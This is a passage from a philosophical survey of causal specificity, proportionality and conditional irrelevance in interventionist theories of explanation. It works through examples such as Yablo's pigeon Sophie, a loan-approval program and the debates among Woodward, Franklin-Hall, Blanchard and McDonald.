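In the lending example, the four bands and the completeness switch each have a variation of information of 0 when varied alone. They differ in influence, but each maps one-to-one onto its effects. If we replace the bands with the 41 whole percentages from 0 to 40, all equally likely, mutual information stays at about 2 bits, but variation of information rises to about 3.4 bits because 10 or 11 percentages lead to each rate.

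One-to-one specificity can therefore improve just because we describe the cause more coarsely. Bourrat accepts that a comparison needs a principled choice of granularity, and suggests using the same type of intervention for all the cases in a research programme. On this proposal, someone comparing the two bacterial strains would treat a single mutation as the unit in both, even though grouping the first strain's variants into pairs would make it look like the second. Information measures can also help us choose the granularity, as in Gebharter and Eronen (2023), *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*.

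### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists distinguish *instructive* causes, which direct a process, from *permissive* causes, which only allow it to happen. In an embryo, a signal from the developing eye is instructive because it makes nearby tissue form a lens. The lens also could not form without the molecules that hold the tissue together, but these are permissive because they do not determine what forms. Woodward suggested that instructive causes are more specific than permissive ones.

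Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that comparing the specificity of two causes does not capture the difference between instructive and permissive causes. If a radio has eight stations and is on half the time, the dial scores only 1.5 bits and the switch scores 1. With four stations, each scores 1 bit. Calcott proposes a "hierarchical" analysis, which measures the influence of one cause at each setting of the other. The dial has 3 bits of influence when the radio is on and none when it is off. The switch is permissive because it controls whether the dial has any influence. In the same way, a complete application permits the ratio to affect the interest rate.

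Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that a direct comparison works if it includes one-to-one specificity. A permissive cause should do worse than an instructive one on both measures. To compare causes with different numbers of values, Bourrat divides variation of information by the joint entropy of cause and effect, giving a score from 0 (perfectly one-to-one) to 1. With 16 stations, the dial scores 0.6 and the switch 0.67, so the dial does better on both measures and counts as instructive. But with eight stations, the dial scores 0.625 and the switch 0.6, so the switch does better on this measure while the dial still does better on the other.

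Bourrat accepts that the distinction "loses its appeal" when the dial has fewer than ten positions. This seems to be a weakness of the approach, because the dial and the switch have the same roles on a radio with six stations as on one with sixteen. Calcott's analysis gives the same result for both radios.

### Do scientists cite the most specific cause?

If specificity makes a cause more explanatory, scientists should tend to cite specific causes. Farrell argues that this tendency does not explain biologists' focus on genes, because some of the specific causes they cite are not genetic. In experiments by the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea, for example, small increases in predator density produced correspondingly small changes in the body size of wood frog tadpoles. Biologists also cite genetic causes that lack specificity, such as the mutation behind Huntington's disease. Farrell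 treats this mutation as a switch, since a person either has it or doesn't, and either develops the disease or doesn't.

Farrell's strongest example is phenylketonuria, a disease in which mutations prevent the body from breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. Symptom severity varies finely with how much phenylalanine a person eats, but is only loosely related to which mutation they have. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, though biologists still call the disease genetic. Doctors treat it mainly by restricting phenylalanine in the diet.

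These cases show that specificity alone cannot explain the focus on genes, but they are weaker evidence that specificity doesn't matter to explanation. The mutation explains why someone has phenylketonuria when most people who eat the same food do not, but diet is often a better answer to the different question of why a patient's symptoms are so severe. Huntington's disease is similar. The mutation is an abnormally long run of repeated DNA, and longer runs tend to bring the disease on earlier, so the gene is a switch for whether someone gets the disease but more like a dial for when they get it.

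## What makes a cause proportional to its effect?

Proportionality is a way to compare descriptions of the same cause. A description is more proportional the closer it comes to including all the detail that matters to the effect and nothing else. This differs from specificity, which is used to compare different causes, such as a dial and a switch.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie. Someone has trained Sophie to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was scarlet, or because it was red. Both claims meet the minimal condition, since she would have ignored a blue target, which is neither scarlet nor red. But "red" seems better, because "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target.

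### Yablo's two conditions

Yablo's definition relies on the fact that some properties are more specific versions of others. Scarlet is a way of being red, and red is a way of being coloured. A cause C is proportional to an effect E if two things are true:

- C is *required*. If any more general version of C had been present without C, E would not have occurred.
- C is *enough*. If C had been present without any given more specific version of it, E would still have occurred.

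Red meets both conditions. Scarlet is not required, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been another shade of red, and being coloured is not enough, because she would not have pecked if the target had been any other colour.

In the loan case, "over 40%" meets both conditions. "46%" is not required, since any other ratio over 40% would also have led to refusal. "Over 30%" is not enough, since a ratio of 35% would have led to an offer.

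A property either meets these conditions or fails them. "46%" and "over 45%" both fail the first, although "over 45%" describes how the program works much more accurately. The conditions also apply only where one property is a more specific version of another. Woodward wanted a standard that comes in degrees and covers variables with any number of values.

### Two counterexamples to Woodward's first version

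Woodward's 2010 condition (P) describes an ideal that causal claims can approach more or less closely. A claim should (a) convey accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur and (b) convey only that information, so the cause should not have alternative states that make no difference to the effect. Franklin-Hall takes this to mean that the values of the cause must match the values of the effect one to one. "Red or not red" matches "pecks or does not peck" in this way, but a variable with a separate value for every shade does not, because many shades lead to a peck.

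Franklin-Hall then shows that some overly detailed descriptions satisfy (P). Suppose a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so the match is one to one and the information is accurate. Under (P), "scarlet rather than cyan" is therefore as good as "red rather than not red". "The ratio was 46% rather than 12%" also satisfies (P), because 46% leads to a refusal, 12% leads to an offer, and the variable has no other values.

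We can construct such a variable for any event that has an interventionist explanation. We describe the actual cause as precisely as we like, then choose as its only alternative an equally precise state in which the event would not have happened. Such a state must exist, because otherwise no intervention on that cause could have prevented the event.

(P) is too lenient in these cases, but it is too strict in one that Shapiro and Sober described in 2012. Suppose that a variable X determines another variable Y by the function Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6, so that Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. Shapiro and Sober were attacking the view that a true causal claim must cite no more than the effect needed. That view has the absurd implication that X's being 3 did not cause Y to be 6, since Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Woodward concedes that the example also counts against clause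 (b), even if (P) is only a standard for good explanations. A causal law is not a worse explanation just because two values of the cause lead to the same effect.

### Woodward's replacement

On Woodward's revised view, a causal claim can go wrong by implying that the effect depends on something when it does not (*falsity*), or by leaving out part of what the effect does depend on (*omission*). The new condition, (P*), applies to claims about the same effect that use different variables and all meet the minimal condition. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully show what the effect depends on.

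An explanation "exhibits" a dependence only if it states the dependence or shows how to work it out. It is not enough for the dependence to follow in principle from some theory. Woodward's example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped create the theory that governs electrons but said in the 1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. The explanation came when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on.

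(P*) deals with both counterexamples. "Scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out the other shades of red, which would also have made Sophie peck, and all the other colours, which would not have. "Red rather than not red" covers them all, so it is better. In Shapiro and Sober's case, the function gives the value of Y for every value of X, so it omits nothing. (P*) does not require a one-to-one match, so it allows the claim that Y was 6 because X was 3.

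Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, separates three qualities that help to show what changed between the two versions. A variable is *exhaustive* if its values cover all the relevant possibilities. It is *accurate* if the rule connecting it to the effect is correct for the possibilities it covers, and *parsimonious* if it makes no distinctions that are irrelevant to the effect. Here are five explanations of the refusal, each read as a rule for predicting the outcome from whole-number ratios between 0% and 100%:

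| Explanation | Ratios covered | Ratios predicted correctly | Parsimonious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% rather than 12% | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 46% rather than any other ratio | 101 | 42 | yes |
| Over 45% rather than 45% or lower | 101 | 96 | yes |
| Over 40% rather than 40% or lower | 101 | 101 | yes |
| Exactly 46%, where any ratio over 40% means refusal | 101 | 101 | no |

On Franklin-Hall's reading, (P) requires accuracy and parsimony but not exhaustiveness, so the first explanation passes. (P*) requires accuracy and exhaustiveness but not parsimony, so the first explanation does badly and the last does well.

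The counts give a rough sense of how proportionality comes in degrees, but they treat all ratios as equally important and ignore everything else. Rubenstein points out that it is hard to say which possibilities are relevant. A platform that can hold 1,000 kg would still collapse under a 1 kg bomb, but this does not undermine an explanation that attributes its collapse to excess weight. Similarly, the table ignores bankruptcy. If we treated every possible route to the effect as relevant, we would face Franklin-Hall's separate objection that the best explanation would then cite a variable that lumps those routes together.

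### Does this still favour general descriptions?

The last two explanations in the table tie under (P*), and Rubenstein sees this as a problem. Without parsimony, we seem to have no reason to prefer general causes, because we can always combine a very specific cause with a complete rule. Woodward accepts that a variable with a value for every shade, together with a list of the shades that Sophie pecks at, explains her pecking as well as "red" does. So (P*) permits coarse descriptions without requiring them, and Woodward uses the further idea of conditional irrelevance to explain when we can leave out the detail.

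Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, thinks that most discussions of proportionality have overlooked the option of describing a cause and stating separately how the effect depended on it. Suppose a hook can hold 20 pounds, and a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off the wall. If we have only one phrase for both, "it weighed over 20 pounds" seems better than "it weighed 32 pounds". But we can instead say that the picture weighed 32 pounds and add that anything over 20 pounds falls.

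The same is true of a letter to the refused applicant. "Your ratio was 46%" explains the refusal poorly on its own. If the lender adds that it refuses anyone with a ratio over 40%, the explanation is complete, and the applicant also learns how far they are from the limit.

### Are disproportional claims false?

Yablo held only that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidate causes, not that a cause must be proportional. Christian List and Peter Menzies went further in 2009, arguing that one thing causes another only if the effect would occur in the relevant situations where the cause is present and would not occur where the cause is absent. Red passes this test, but scarlet fails because without scarlet there might have been another shade of red, and Sophie would still have pecked. On their account, therefore, the scarlet colour did not cause her to peck.

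List and Menzies wanted this result to answer an argument about the mind by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim argued that if a brain state is sufficient to produce an action, the mental state that depends on it adds nothing to causing the action. List and Menzies reply that the mental state may be the proportional cause. In that case the particular brain state is not a cause, because the person would have acted the same way if a different brain state had produced the same mental state.

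McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, objects that the proportionality requirement makes many ordinary causal claims false. For example, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would have killed him too. A dog's bark woke the baby, but any other loud noise would have done the same. List and Menzies could reply that these claims are false only if another poison or noise would actually have replaced the original. McDonnell answers that we are not told in the pigeon story that another red target would have replaced the scarlet one, so the cases should be treated alike.

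Backup causes are a further problem for List and Menzies. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but Billy would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. List and Menzies must deny that Suzy's throw caused the break, although they can say that "a child's throw" did. McDonnell notes that philosophers of causation agree that Suzy's throw was a cause.

Woodward instead holds that disproportional claims can be true but explain less. One reason is that proportionality, unlike truth, comes in degrees. The scarlet and cyan example provides another. "Scarlet rather than not scarlet" is false on the stricter reading of the minimal condition, because some ways of making the target not scarlet would leave it red. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true even on that reading, but is still a worse explanation than "red", so we need a standard other than truth to explain what is wrong with it.

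A third view is that disproportional claims are misleading rather than false. Thomas Bontly argued in 2005 that people expect speakers to give no more detail than necessary, so someone who mentions scarlet implies that the shade mattered. Cei Maslen has questioned whether the more specific claim gives more information. If causes are in some sense sufficient for their effects, citing red as the cause implies that any shade of red would have had the same effect, which citing scarlet does not imply.

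Bontly is probably right that such claims mislead. An applicant told only that their ratio was 46% may well think that 45% would have been low enough. Even an applicant who avoids this mistake does not know what ratio they need, which supports Woodward's view that the claim leaves out something an explanation should provide.

### Proportional to what?

(P*) compares explanations of the same explanandum. When the refused applicant asks why they got no offer, the alternatives are refusal and an offer at any interest rate, so "over 40%" includes everything about the ratio that matters. If another applicant asks why their rate is 8%, "the ratio was 40% or lower" explains why they got a loan but not why their rate is 8%. They need to know that their ratio was over 30% and up to 40%, and which rates go with the other bands.

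Woodward accepts that proportionality depends partly on our interests, since we choose what to explain, but thinks the same is true of any theory of explanation. The rest depends on the system, as it does with the choice of variables in general. For example, our interests don't affect whether the program's cut-off for refusal is 40% or 45%.

One cause may also have several effects that need different amounts of detail. Hitchcock notes that a picture's weight affects whether it falls, what it costs to ship and whether someone can lift it. Knowing that the picture weighs over 20 pounds doesn't much help someone who can lift 50. It makes more sense to use the weight in pounds for all of these effects than to invent a new variable for each. Woodward agrees and suggests that we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs. Temperature, pressure and volume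 form such a group, because their values explain one another without any information about individual molecules.

A finer variable can also be useful if the causal relationship may change. If the lender lowers its limit, we can apply the new limit to the exact ratios to see who qualifies, but we can't do this if we recorded only whether each ratio was over 40%.

### At what level do people generalise?

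Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, proposed that people think of a cause at the level of generality that best predicts its effect. They measured this by the *contrast*:

contrast = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

For example, smoking cigarettes should have a higher contrast for lung cancer than inhaling fumes, because many fumes are harmless. It should also have a higher contrast than smoking one particular brand, because people who smoke other brands get cancer too. In the loan case, if all 101 ratios are equally likely, "over 40%" has a contrast of 1. The contrast falls to 0.86 for "over 30%", which is too general, and to 0.41 for "46%", which is too specific.

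Lien and Cheng tested the proposal by asking 96 students to work out what made a plant bloom. The students saw pictures of substances that varied in colour and shape, and how many plants out of ten bloomed after receiving each one. For half the students, cool colours usually led to blooming and warm colours did not. The contrast was 0.46 for a single shade, 0.52 for a colour such as yellow, 0.67 for warm against cool, and 0.44 for all colours together. For the other half, blooming depended on whether the shape was irregular, and the contrast was again highest at that fairly general level.

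The students then grouped new substances by what they thought caused blooming. One substance had an unfamiliar warm colour, and they could put it with a substance of a different warm colour or with one of exactly the same shape. Of the students trained on colour, 56% chose the other warm colour, compared with 2% of those trained on shape. Another substance had an unfamiliar irregular shape, and they could put it with a substance of a different irregular shape or with one of exactly the same colour. Of the students trained on shape, 69% chose the other irregular shape, compared with 6% of those trained on colour.

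When Lien and Cheng asked 20 other students to sort the pictures by similarity, none of them began by separating warm from cool colours or regular from irregular shapes, so these categories did not simply stand out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that causal information affects how generally people describe a cause. But 42% of the group trained on colour still matched the new warm substance by shape, and nobody had to say whether a general or a specific causal claim was better. In a later post, *Proportionality*, Woodward called this the only systematic evidence on the subject he knew of, and said there seemed to be no experiments on claims like the ones about Sophie.

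### Do people reject disproportional causes?

Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, used cases closer to the pigeon example. Participants read about "yorgis", imaginary plants that give lizards a disease called arteritis, or about a similar case involving rocks. In one version, all yorgis were made of "alpha" molecules. In the other, some were made of alpha molecules and some of "beta" molecules, and both kinds caused arteritis. When a lizard gets arteritis from an alpha yorgi, we can explain this by saying that the plant was a yorgi or that it was made of alpha molecules. If there are two kinds, the second explanation is too specific, just as "scarlet" is, because a beta yorgi would also have caused the disease.

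In the first experiment, 68 people had to choose one answer. With one kind of molecule, significantly more of them chose the molecules than the plant. With two kinds, the plant, which is the more general answer, was more popular than before, as proportionality would predict, but people did not significantly prefer either answer.

In the second experiment, 322 people could say that both answers were true. With two kinds of molecule, between 60% and 74% did so, depending on whether they were asked what "made the difference to", "caused" or "physically produced" the effect. But some people rejected the overly specific answer. Among the two-thirds who agreed that a yorgi or rock is nothing more than its particles, 10% to 23% accepted only the general answer when there were two kinds of molecule, compared with 0% to 5% when there was one.

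In the third experiment, with 218 people, the effect also came in two forms. Alpha yorgis stretched the lining of the lizard's arteries, beta yorgis made tiny holes in it, and both kinds of damage counted as arteritis. A lizard ate a beta yorgi and got holes. When the question was about arteritis, 47% to 67% again accepted both answers. But when the question was about the holes, 62% to 73% said only the molecules were the cause. Being a yorgi is too general to explain the holes, because an alpha yorgi would not have made any.

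People therefore seem to tolerate overly specific causes much more than overly general ones. This resembles Woodward's view of stability, on which it matters more that the effect occurs when the cause is present than that it doesn't occur when the cause is absent. The effect can fail to occur when an overly general cause is present, and it can occur when an overly specific one is absent.

The results are a problem for List and Menzies, who appealed partly to intuition, because most people were willing to call an overly specific claim true. They fit Woodward's view better, but they give little evidence about whether people find such claims less explanatory. Only the first experiment made people choose between answers, and the answer about molecules also hinted at *how* the plant caused the disease, while "scarlet" doesn't hint at how the color makes the pigeon peck. Blanchard and colleagues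 add that people may be less willing to accept the specific answer when a cause comes in many forms instead of two.

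## Do the criteria favour explanations that are too general to be useful?

Proportionality gives us a reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet", because "red" covers more of the situations in which Sophie would peck. But other things can also make a pigeon peck, and a variable that covered them too would be more general still. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists have no good way to stop at "red", so their criteria favour explanations that contain almost no information about what happened.

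### From "red" to a list of everything

The argument starts from "scarlet rather than cyan", which satisfies Woodward's condition (P). To exclude it, an interventionist can add that a good cause variable must be *exhaustive*. Franklin-Hall takes this to mean that the variable's values must cover every way the effect, or its absence, could come about.

Almost every effect can come about in several ways. A bat or dynamite can break a vase, and whisky or salmonella can make someone vomit. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates part of her brain. The most exhaustive variable then has one value for "red target, or food, or tickling, or brain stimulation" and another for "none of these". This variable also meets (P), because its two values match pecking and not pecking. By these standards it explains a peck better than "red" does, even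 if the only cause present was a scarlet target.

The same reasoning applies in science. If foxes multiplied last year and ate most of the local rabbits, an ecologist would cite the foxes to explain why so few rabbits are left. The most exhaustive explanation would be "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens", but scientists don't explain things this way. Franklin-Hall thinks this is partly because such explanations really are worse, since they leave out which of these things happened.

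Stability might count against explanations that are too general. Each way of getting Sophie to peck needs its own background conditions. She can see a red target only in the light, and she may be able to smell food only if the air circulates. The lumped claim holds only when all these conditions do, so Franklin-Hall accepts that it is less stable than the claim about red. If we weighed exhaustivity against stability, the best explanation might be one of intermediate generality.

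We can meet all the criteria, without trading one off against another, by writing the background conditions into the variable. We replace "a red target" with "a red target in good light, in front of a pigeon whose visual nerves are intact", do the same for the other routes, and join the results with "or". The new variable still has two values, so it meets (P). It covers every complete situation in which Sophie would peck, so it is exhaustive. It is also perfectly stable, because there are no background conditions left to change. Yet the explanation amounts to "Sophie was in one of the situations in which she pecks". The playwright Molière mocked doctors who explained that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleepy. Franklin-Hall remarks that an interventionist would have to criticise this explanation partly for containing too much.

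### The lumped explanation of a refused loan

The objection is even stronger for the lending program. "The ratio was above 40% or there was a recent bankruptcy" is true of every applicant the program refuses and false of everyone else. The ratio alone does not separate the two groups, because the program also refuses applicants with low ratios who were recently bankrupt. So the lumped variable is *more* stable here, even before we add any background conditions.

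The lumped variable is also more specific in both senses. Suppose half of applicants have a ratio above 40% and half have a recent bankruptcy, independently of the ratio, so the program refuses three-quarters of applicants. The lumped variable provides 0.81 bits of information about whether there is an offer, while knowing whether the ratio is above 40% provides only 0.31. Variation of information, for which lower is better, is 0 for the lumped variable and 1.19 for whether the ratio is above 40%.

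We can even protect the explanation against changes to the program by writing the rules into it: "the applicant failed at least one of the tests in force at the time". That would be true of every refusal under any rules, and about as helpful as the dormitive virtue. The original lumped explanation has a milder form of the same fault:

| Ratio above 40%? | Recent bankruptcy? | Outcome | What would have to differ for an offer |
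|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | refusal | the ratio |
| no | yes | refusal | the bankruptcy |
| yes | yes | refusal | both |
| no | no | offer | nothing |

The lumped variable has the same value in the first three rows, so nobody could work out from the lumped explanation that the applicant with a ratio of 46% is in the first row.

### Woodward: keep separate causes separate

Woodward replies that we need to distinguish variables from their values. A cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg, so these masses are two values of one variable. But red targets and tickling can occur together or separately, and an experimenter can change each independently, so Woodward treats them as distinct variables.

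Merging the red target and tickling into one variable would lose information. If we blindfold Sophie, red targets will no longer make her peck, but tickling still will. We can show this by deleting the arrow from the red target if the diagram has a separate arrow from each cause to pecking, but not if it has a single arrow from the lumped variable. The separate variables therefore show more fully what pecking depends on, as (P*) requires.

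Scientific practice also supports treating different causes as separate variables. Methods for discovering causes from data use patterns that merging the variables would destroy. For example, if we know that Sophie pecked, learning that nobody tickled her makes it more likely that she saw a red target, even if tickling and red targets are otherwise unrelated.

This reply excludes the lumped explanation of the refusal. If the lender stopped considering bankruptcies but kept the 40% limit, applicants in the second row of the table would get an offer. We can work this out from the separate variables but not from the lumped variable alone.

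Franklin-Hall anticipated this kind of reply and objected that if several variables together can be exhaustive, "scarlet rather than cyan" could be reintroduced as one of them, with others to cover the remaining colours. Woodward's rule seems to prevent this. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, so the shades have to be values of the same variable. Franklin-Hall also objected that explanations with several variables revive the earlier worry that the most detailed description will always be preferred. That depends on when finer detail stops making a difference.

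A bigger problem is that scientists often merge variables that can change independently. Payments and income can change independently, for example, so the rule seems to forbid combining them into a ratio. A plausible answer is that payments and income affect the program's decision only through the ratio, whereas the ratio and bankruptcy are separate tests, either of which the lender could drop. But Woodward does not give a general account of when merging is acceptable.

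The reply is also mainly about general causal relationships, while the refused applicant is asking about a single event. Woodward adds only briefly that if a red target alone caused a particular peck, the fact that tickling would also have worked is arguably irrelevant to that peck.

### Blanchard: which changes would have prevented the event?

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defends interventionism for single events. The "Goldilocks problem", named by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, is to say what makes an explanation neither too detailed nor too general.

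For Blanchard, we explain an event to identify interventions that would have changed it. "Red rather than not red" covers every such intervention that "scarlet rather than cyan" does, because making the target cyan is one way of making it not red. It also covers many others, so it is strictly more informative. The lumped explanation is not strictly more informative than "red". It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if the target had been another colour *and* nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her, but not that changing the colour would have been enough.

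Blanchard therefore gives an explanation credit for covering more *alternatives* to the states it already covers, but not for adding independent circumstances. Crimson is an alternative to scarlet because a target cannot be both, whereas tickling is not an alternative to red. This restriction removes the reason to prefer the lumped explanation, but it does not yet make that explanation worse.

To show that the lumped explanation is worse, Blanchard adds a principle called Specificity, which is different from Woodward's criterion of the same name. It applies when a lumped variable joins several circumstances, and changing one of them would have prevented the event but changing any of the others would not. Other things being equal, an explanation should then cite the one that mattered, because the lumped explanation wrongly suggests that changing the others might have worked. In the loan case,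 lowering the ratio would have brought an offer, but there was no bankruptcy to remove, so "The ratio was above 40%" is the better explanation. This seems to be the most direct account of what is wrong with the lumped explanation, since an applicant who received it might look for a bankruptcy that never happened.

One could also describe "red" as a lump of "scarlet" and "some other shade of red". But a target has only one colour, so making it blue would have prevented the peck whatever its shade. Blanchard's principle therefore does not count against "red".

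The principle's implications are less clear for an applicant who has both a high ratio and a recent bankruptcy, because changing only one of these would not have brought an offer. Blanchard suggests counting a circumstance if changing it would have made a difference under suitable conditions, such as the absence of the other cause. Both circumstances then count, so the principle gives no reason to cite the ratio alone. This seems right, because the applicant needs to know about both. But they also need to know that both circumstances were present, and we can tell them that only if we keep the variables separate, as Woodward recommends.

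Some ordinary causes also look lumped. "A bankruptcy in the last two years" is equivalent to "a bankruptcy last year or the year before". If an applicant's only bankruptcy was last year, changing the record for the year before would not have helped, so the principle seems to count against an ordinary explanation. Blanchard considers a similar worry about "a red stimulus", which could be a tile or a shirt, and answers that the phrase refers to the particular object Sophie saw. We can likewise take "a recent bankruptcy" to refer to the one that occurred. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, however, Rubenstein thinks the principle may still count many ordinary causes as lumped unless we add an account of which things belong together.

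Blanchard does not object to lumped answers to general questions. If someone asks why pigeons peck, a list of everything that makes them peck is a good answer. Similarly, a regulator who asks whom the program refuses needs to know "a ratio above 40% or a recent bankruptcy".

Sometimes a single case needs both a general and a specific explanation. If four islands are joined by bridges, and two have an odd number of bridges and two an even number, nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and return to the start, because that requires every island to have an even number. "At least one island has an odd number" is a lumped explanation. Blanchard thinks we should add which islands have an odd number but keep the general condition. Removing one bridge from each of the two odd islands could make the other two odd, and the walk would still be impossible.

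### McDonald: context limits the possible values

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald requires a variable to take at least one of its values in a given context (exhaustivity) and at most one (exclusivity). This exhaustivity requirement is much less demanding than Franklin-Hall's, because it covers only the possible states of one thing, such as the colour of a paint chip, and not every route to an effect. "Red or not red" already meets it, so there is no need to add tickling. "Scarlet or cyan" normally fails, because the chip could be beige. But if the chip came from a factory that made only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable would pass, and "scarlet" would be proportional to the peck.

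McDonald uses exclusivity to argue that we need separate variables for causes that can occur together. Drinking hemlock killed Socrates, and eating it would have killed him too. He could have done both, so we should represent eating and drinking separately. If we then hold eating fixed at "no", drinking makes the difference to whether he died. But suppose the jailer was certain to give him either leaves or a drink, and could not afford both. Eating and drinking could then be values of one variable, and the proportional cause would be that he *consumed* hemlock.

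In *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims*, McDonald (2020) argues that the two requirements also answer the objection about lumped causes. Taken literally, they don't exclude the lumped variable in the loan case. Every applicant either meets at least one of the conditions for refusal or meets neither, so the variable always takes exactly one of its two values. The further rule that properties that can occur together need separate variables does exclude it, but that is essentially Woodward's rule. McDonald also assumes that a variable describes one type of property, which would exclude a mixture of debt and bankruptcy unless someone argued that both belong to a single type called "credit risk".

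Context can still matter. If the lender's website turned away anyone with a recent bankruptcy before they could apply, "the ratio was above 40%" would cover every refusal by the program. *Actual Causation* (McDonald 2022) develops this idea into the view that causation itself is relative to a set of background possibilities. Appealing to context does not help with the actual lending program, though, because applicants with recent bankruptcies do reach it.

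### Lumps of alternatives

Woodward's and McDonald's rules separate causes that can occur together, and Blanchard's principle penalises combining independent circumstances. Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, describes a case in which Sophie, trained to peck at both red and green, pecks at a scarlet tile. A tile cannot be red and green all over, so these colours are alternatives, and "red or green" breaks none of these restrictions. Rubenstein thinks that "red" should still count as a cause of the peck.

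Rubenstein's solution is to require causes to be *cohesive*, which depends on how similar the states they cover are to one another. Shades of red lie together in the space of colours, but red and green do not. Cohesiveness does not depend on wording. "Red or orange" is cohesive although it contains "or", and inventing the word "gred" for "red or green" would not make it cohesive.

"Red or green" may not be a bad explanation, however. Someone who learned only that Sophie pecked because the tile was red rather than not red would wrongly expect her to ignore a green one. Suppose the lending program also refused anyone with a ratio below 2%, on the assumption that some debts were missing from the application. Applicants could then learn from "above 40% or below 2%" which ratios to avoid, although this applicant would not learn whether to raise or lower their own. As with Hitchcock's picture,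 stating the applicant's actual ratio along with the rule would solve that.

Cohesion also needs a precise definition before it can settle the original loan case. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* raises the question of whether any path between two covered states is enough or the path must be straight. If we plot the ratio against the time since an applicant's last bankruptcy, the refusals form an L shape. The lumped variable would therefore be cohesive if any path is enough, but not if the path must be straight.

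### Natural properties and things people can change

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further restriction on variables, and discusses two candidates without fully endorsing either. The first allows only variables that describe "natural" properties, which Lewis thought mark real divisions in the world. This would presumably exclude "red target or food or tickling". But if we identify natural properties by which ones scientists use, we have done little more than report what scientists do. The restriction would also conflict with Woodward's aim of avoiding heavy metaphysical commitments.

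Rubenstein thinks naturalness is no more mysterious than other notions in theories of causation, such as laws of nature, but doubts that it gives the right results. Suppose Sophie pecks at red and yellow targets, and physicists discover that all and only red and yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, which her eyes can't tell apart from other photons. "Red or yellow" would then be fairly natural, but this would not make it a better explanation of why she pecked. Naturalness helps even less in the loan case, because nothing in nature separates ratios above 40% from the rest. A restriction strict enough to exclude the lumped variable might therefore exclude the good explanation too.

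The other candidate comes from John Campbell, who prefers variables that people can currently manipulate. We can change someone's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by altering their neurons, which might be why psychological explanations of behaviour are often better. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on what tools we happen to have, and that astrophysicists explain many things that nobody can manipulate.

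The lending program supports this objection. Applicants can't undo a bankruptcy, so if we allowed only variables that they could change, we could not cite a bankruptcy to explain a refusal, even when it was the only reason. The restriction also would not clearly exclude the lumped variable, because the applicant with a ratio of 46% can change that variable's value by reducing their payments.

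## When is a coarse variable as good as a fine one?

Franklin-Hall worries that interventionists must always prefer the most detailed description. Woodward replies that detail adds nothing to an explanation once it stops making a difference to the effect. This is called *conditional irrelevance*.

### What conditional irrelevance requires

Fine detail is irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a coarse variable, if three things are true:

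- Some intervention on the coarse variable changes the effect.
- Some intervention on the fine detail changes the effect.
- If we hold the coarse variable at any one of its values, no change to the fine detail that is compatible with that value changes the effect.

For an applicant with no recent bankruptcy, let the exact ratio be the fine variable and "over 40% or not" the coarse one. Lowering the ratio from 46% to 38% turns a refusal into an offer, so the exact ratio makes a difference, but this also changes the coarse variable. The program refuses at any ratio over 40%, whether 41% or 95%, and makes an offer at any ratio of 40% or lower. So once we know whether the ratio is over 40%, the exact figure is irrelevant to whether there is an offer.

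It is still relevant to the interest rate, so conditional irrelevance depends on the explanandum, as proportionality does.

Philosophers who defend coarse explanations have often appealed to *multiple realisability*, which means that a coarse state can come about in several finer ways. Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is much more demanding. "Over 30%" is multiply realisable, since 35% and 46% are both over 30%. But 35% leads to an offer and 46% to a refusal, so we cannot ignore the difference between them.

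### Permission to leave detail out

When conditional irrelevance holds, the coarse variable represents everything about the cause that the effect depends on, so (P*) allows us to use it. A fine variable with a complete rule does just as well. Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is *no worse* than the fine one, even if we could produce both.

This modest claim is most useful when we can't use the fine variable. A complete description of a gas would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Nobody can calculate the pressure of a real gas from all of these, but at a given temperature and volume, almost all arrangements of the molecules produce the same pressure.

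Human limitations explain why we want coarse explanations but not why such explanations exist, since we would want them just as much if there were none. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff noted in 1999 that a simple computer model can reproduce realistic fluid flow while leaving out most of what the fluid's particles do. They wrote that if nature were less convenient, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

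Conditional irrelevance can also hold for some details and not others. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, points out that the discovery of quantum mechanics hardly changed how biologists work. Yet if matter were not quantum-mechanical, atoms would be unstable and there would be no organisms to study. Similarly, Woodward expects facts about neurons to affect many psychological phenomena even when we hold the psychological variables fixed. The best explanation would then combine neural and psychological variables.

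### Is a coarse explanation ever better?

Some philosophers argue for a stronger conclusion than that the coarse variable is no worse than the fine one. List and Menzies, for example, denied that the finer state is a cause at all in such cases, a view Woodward rejects.

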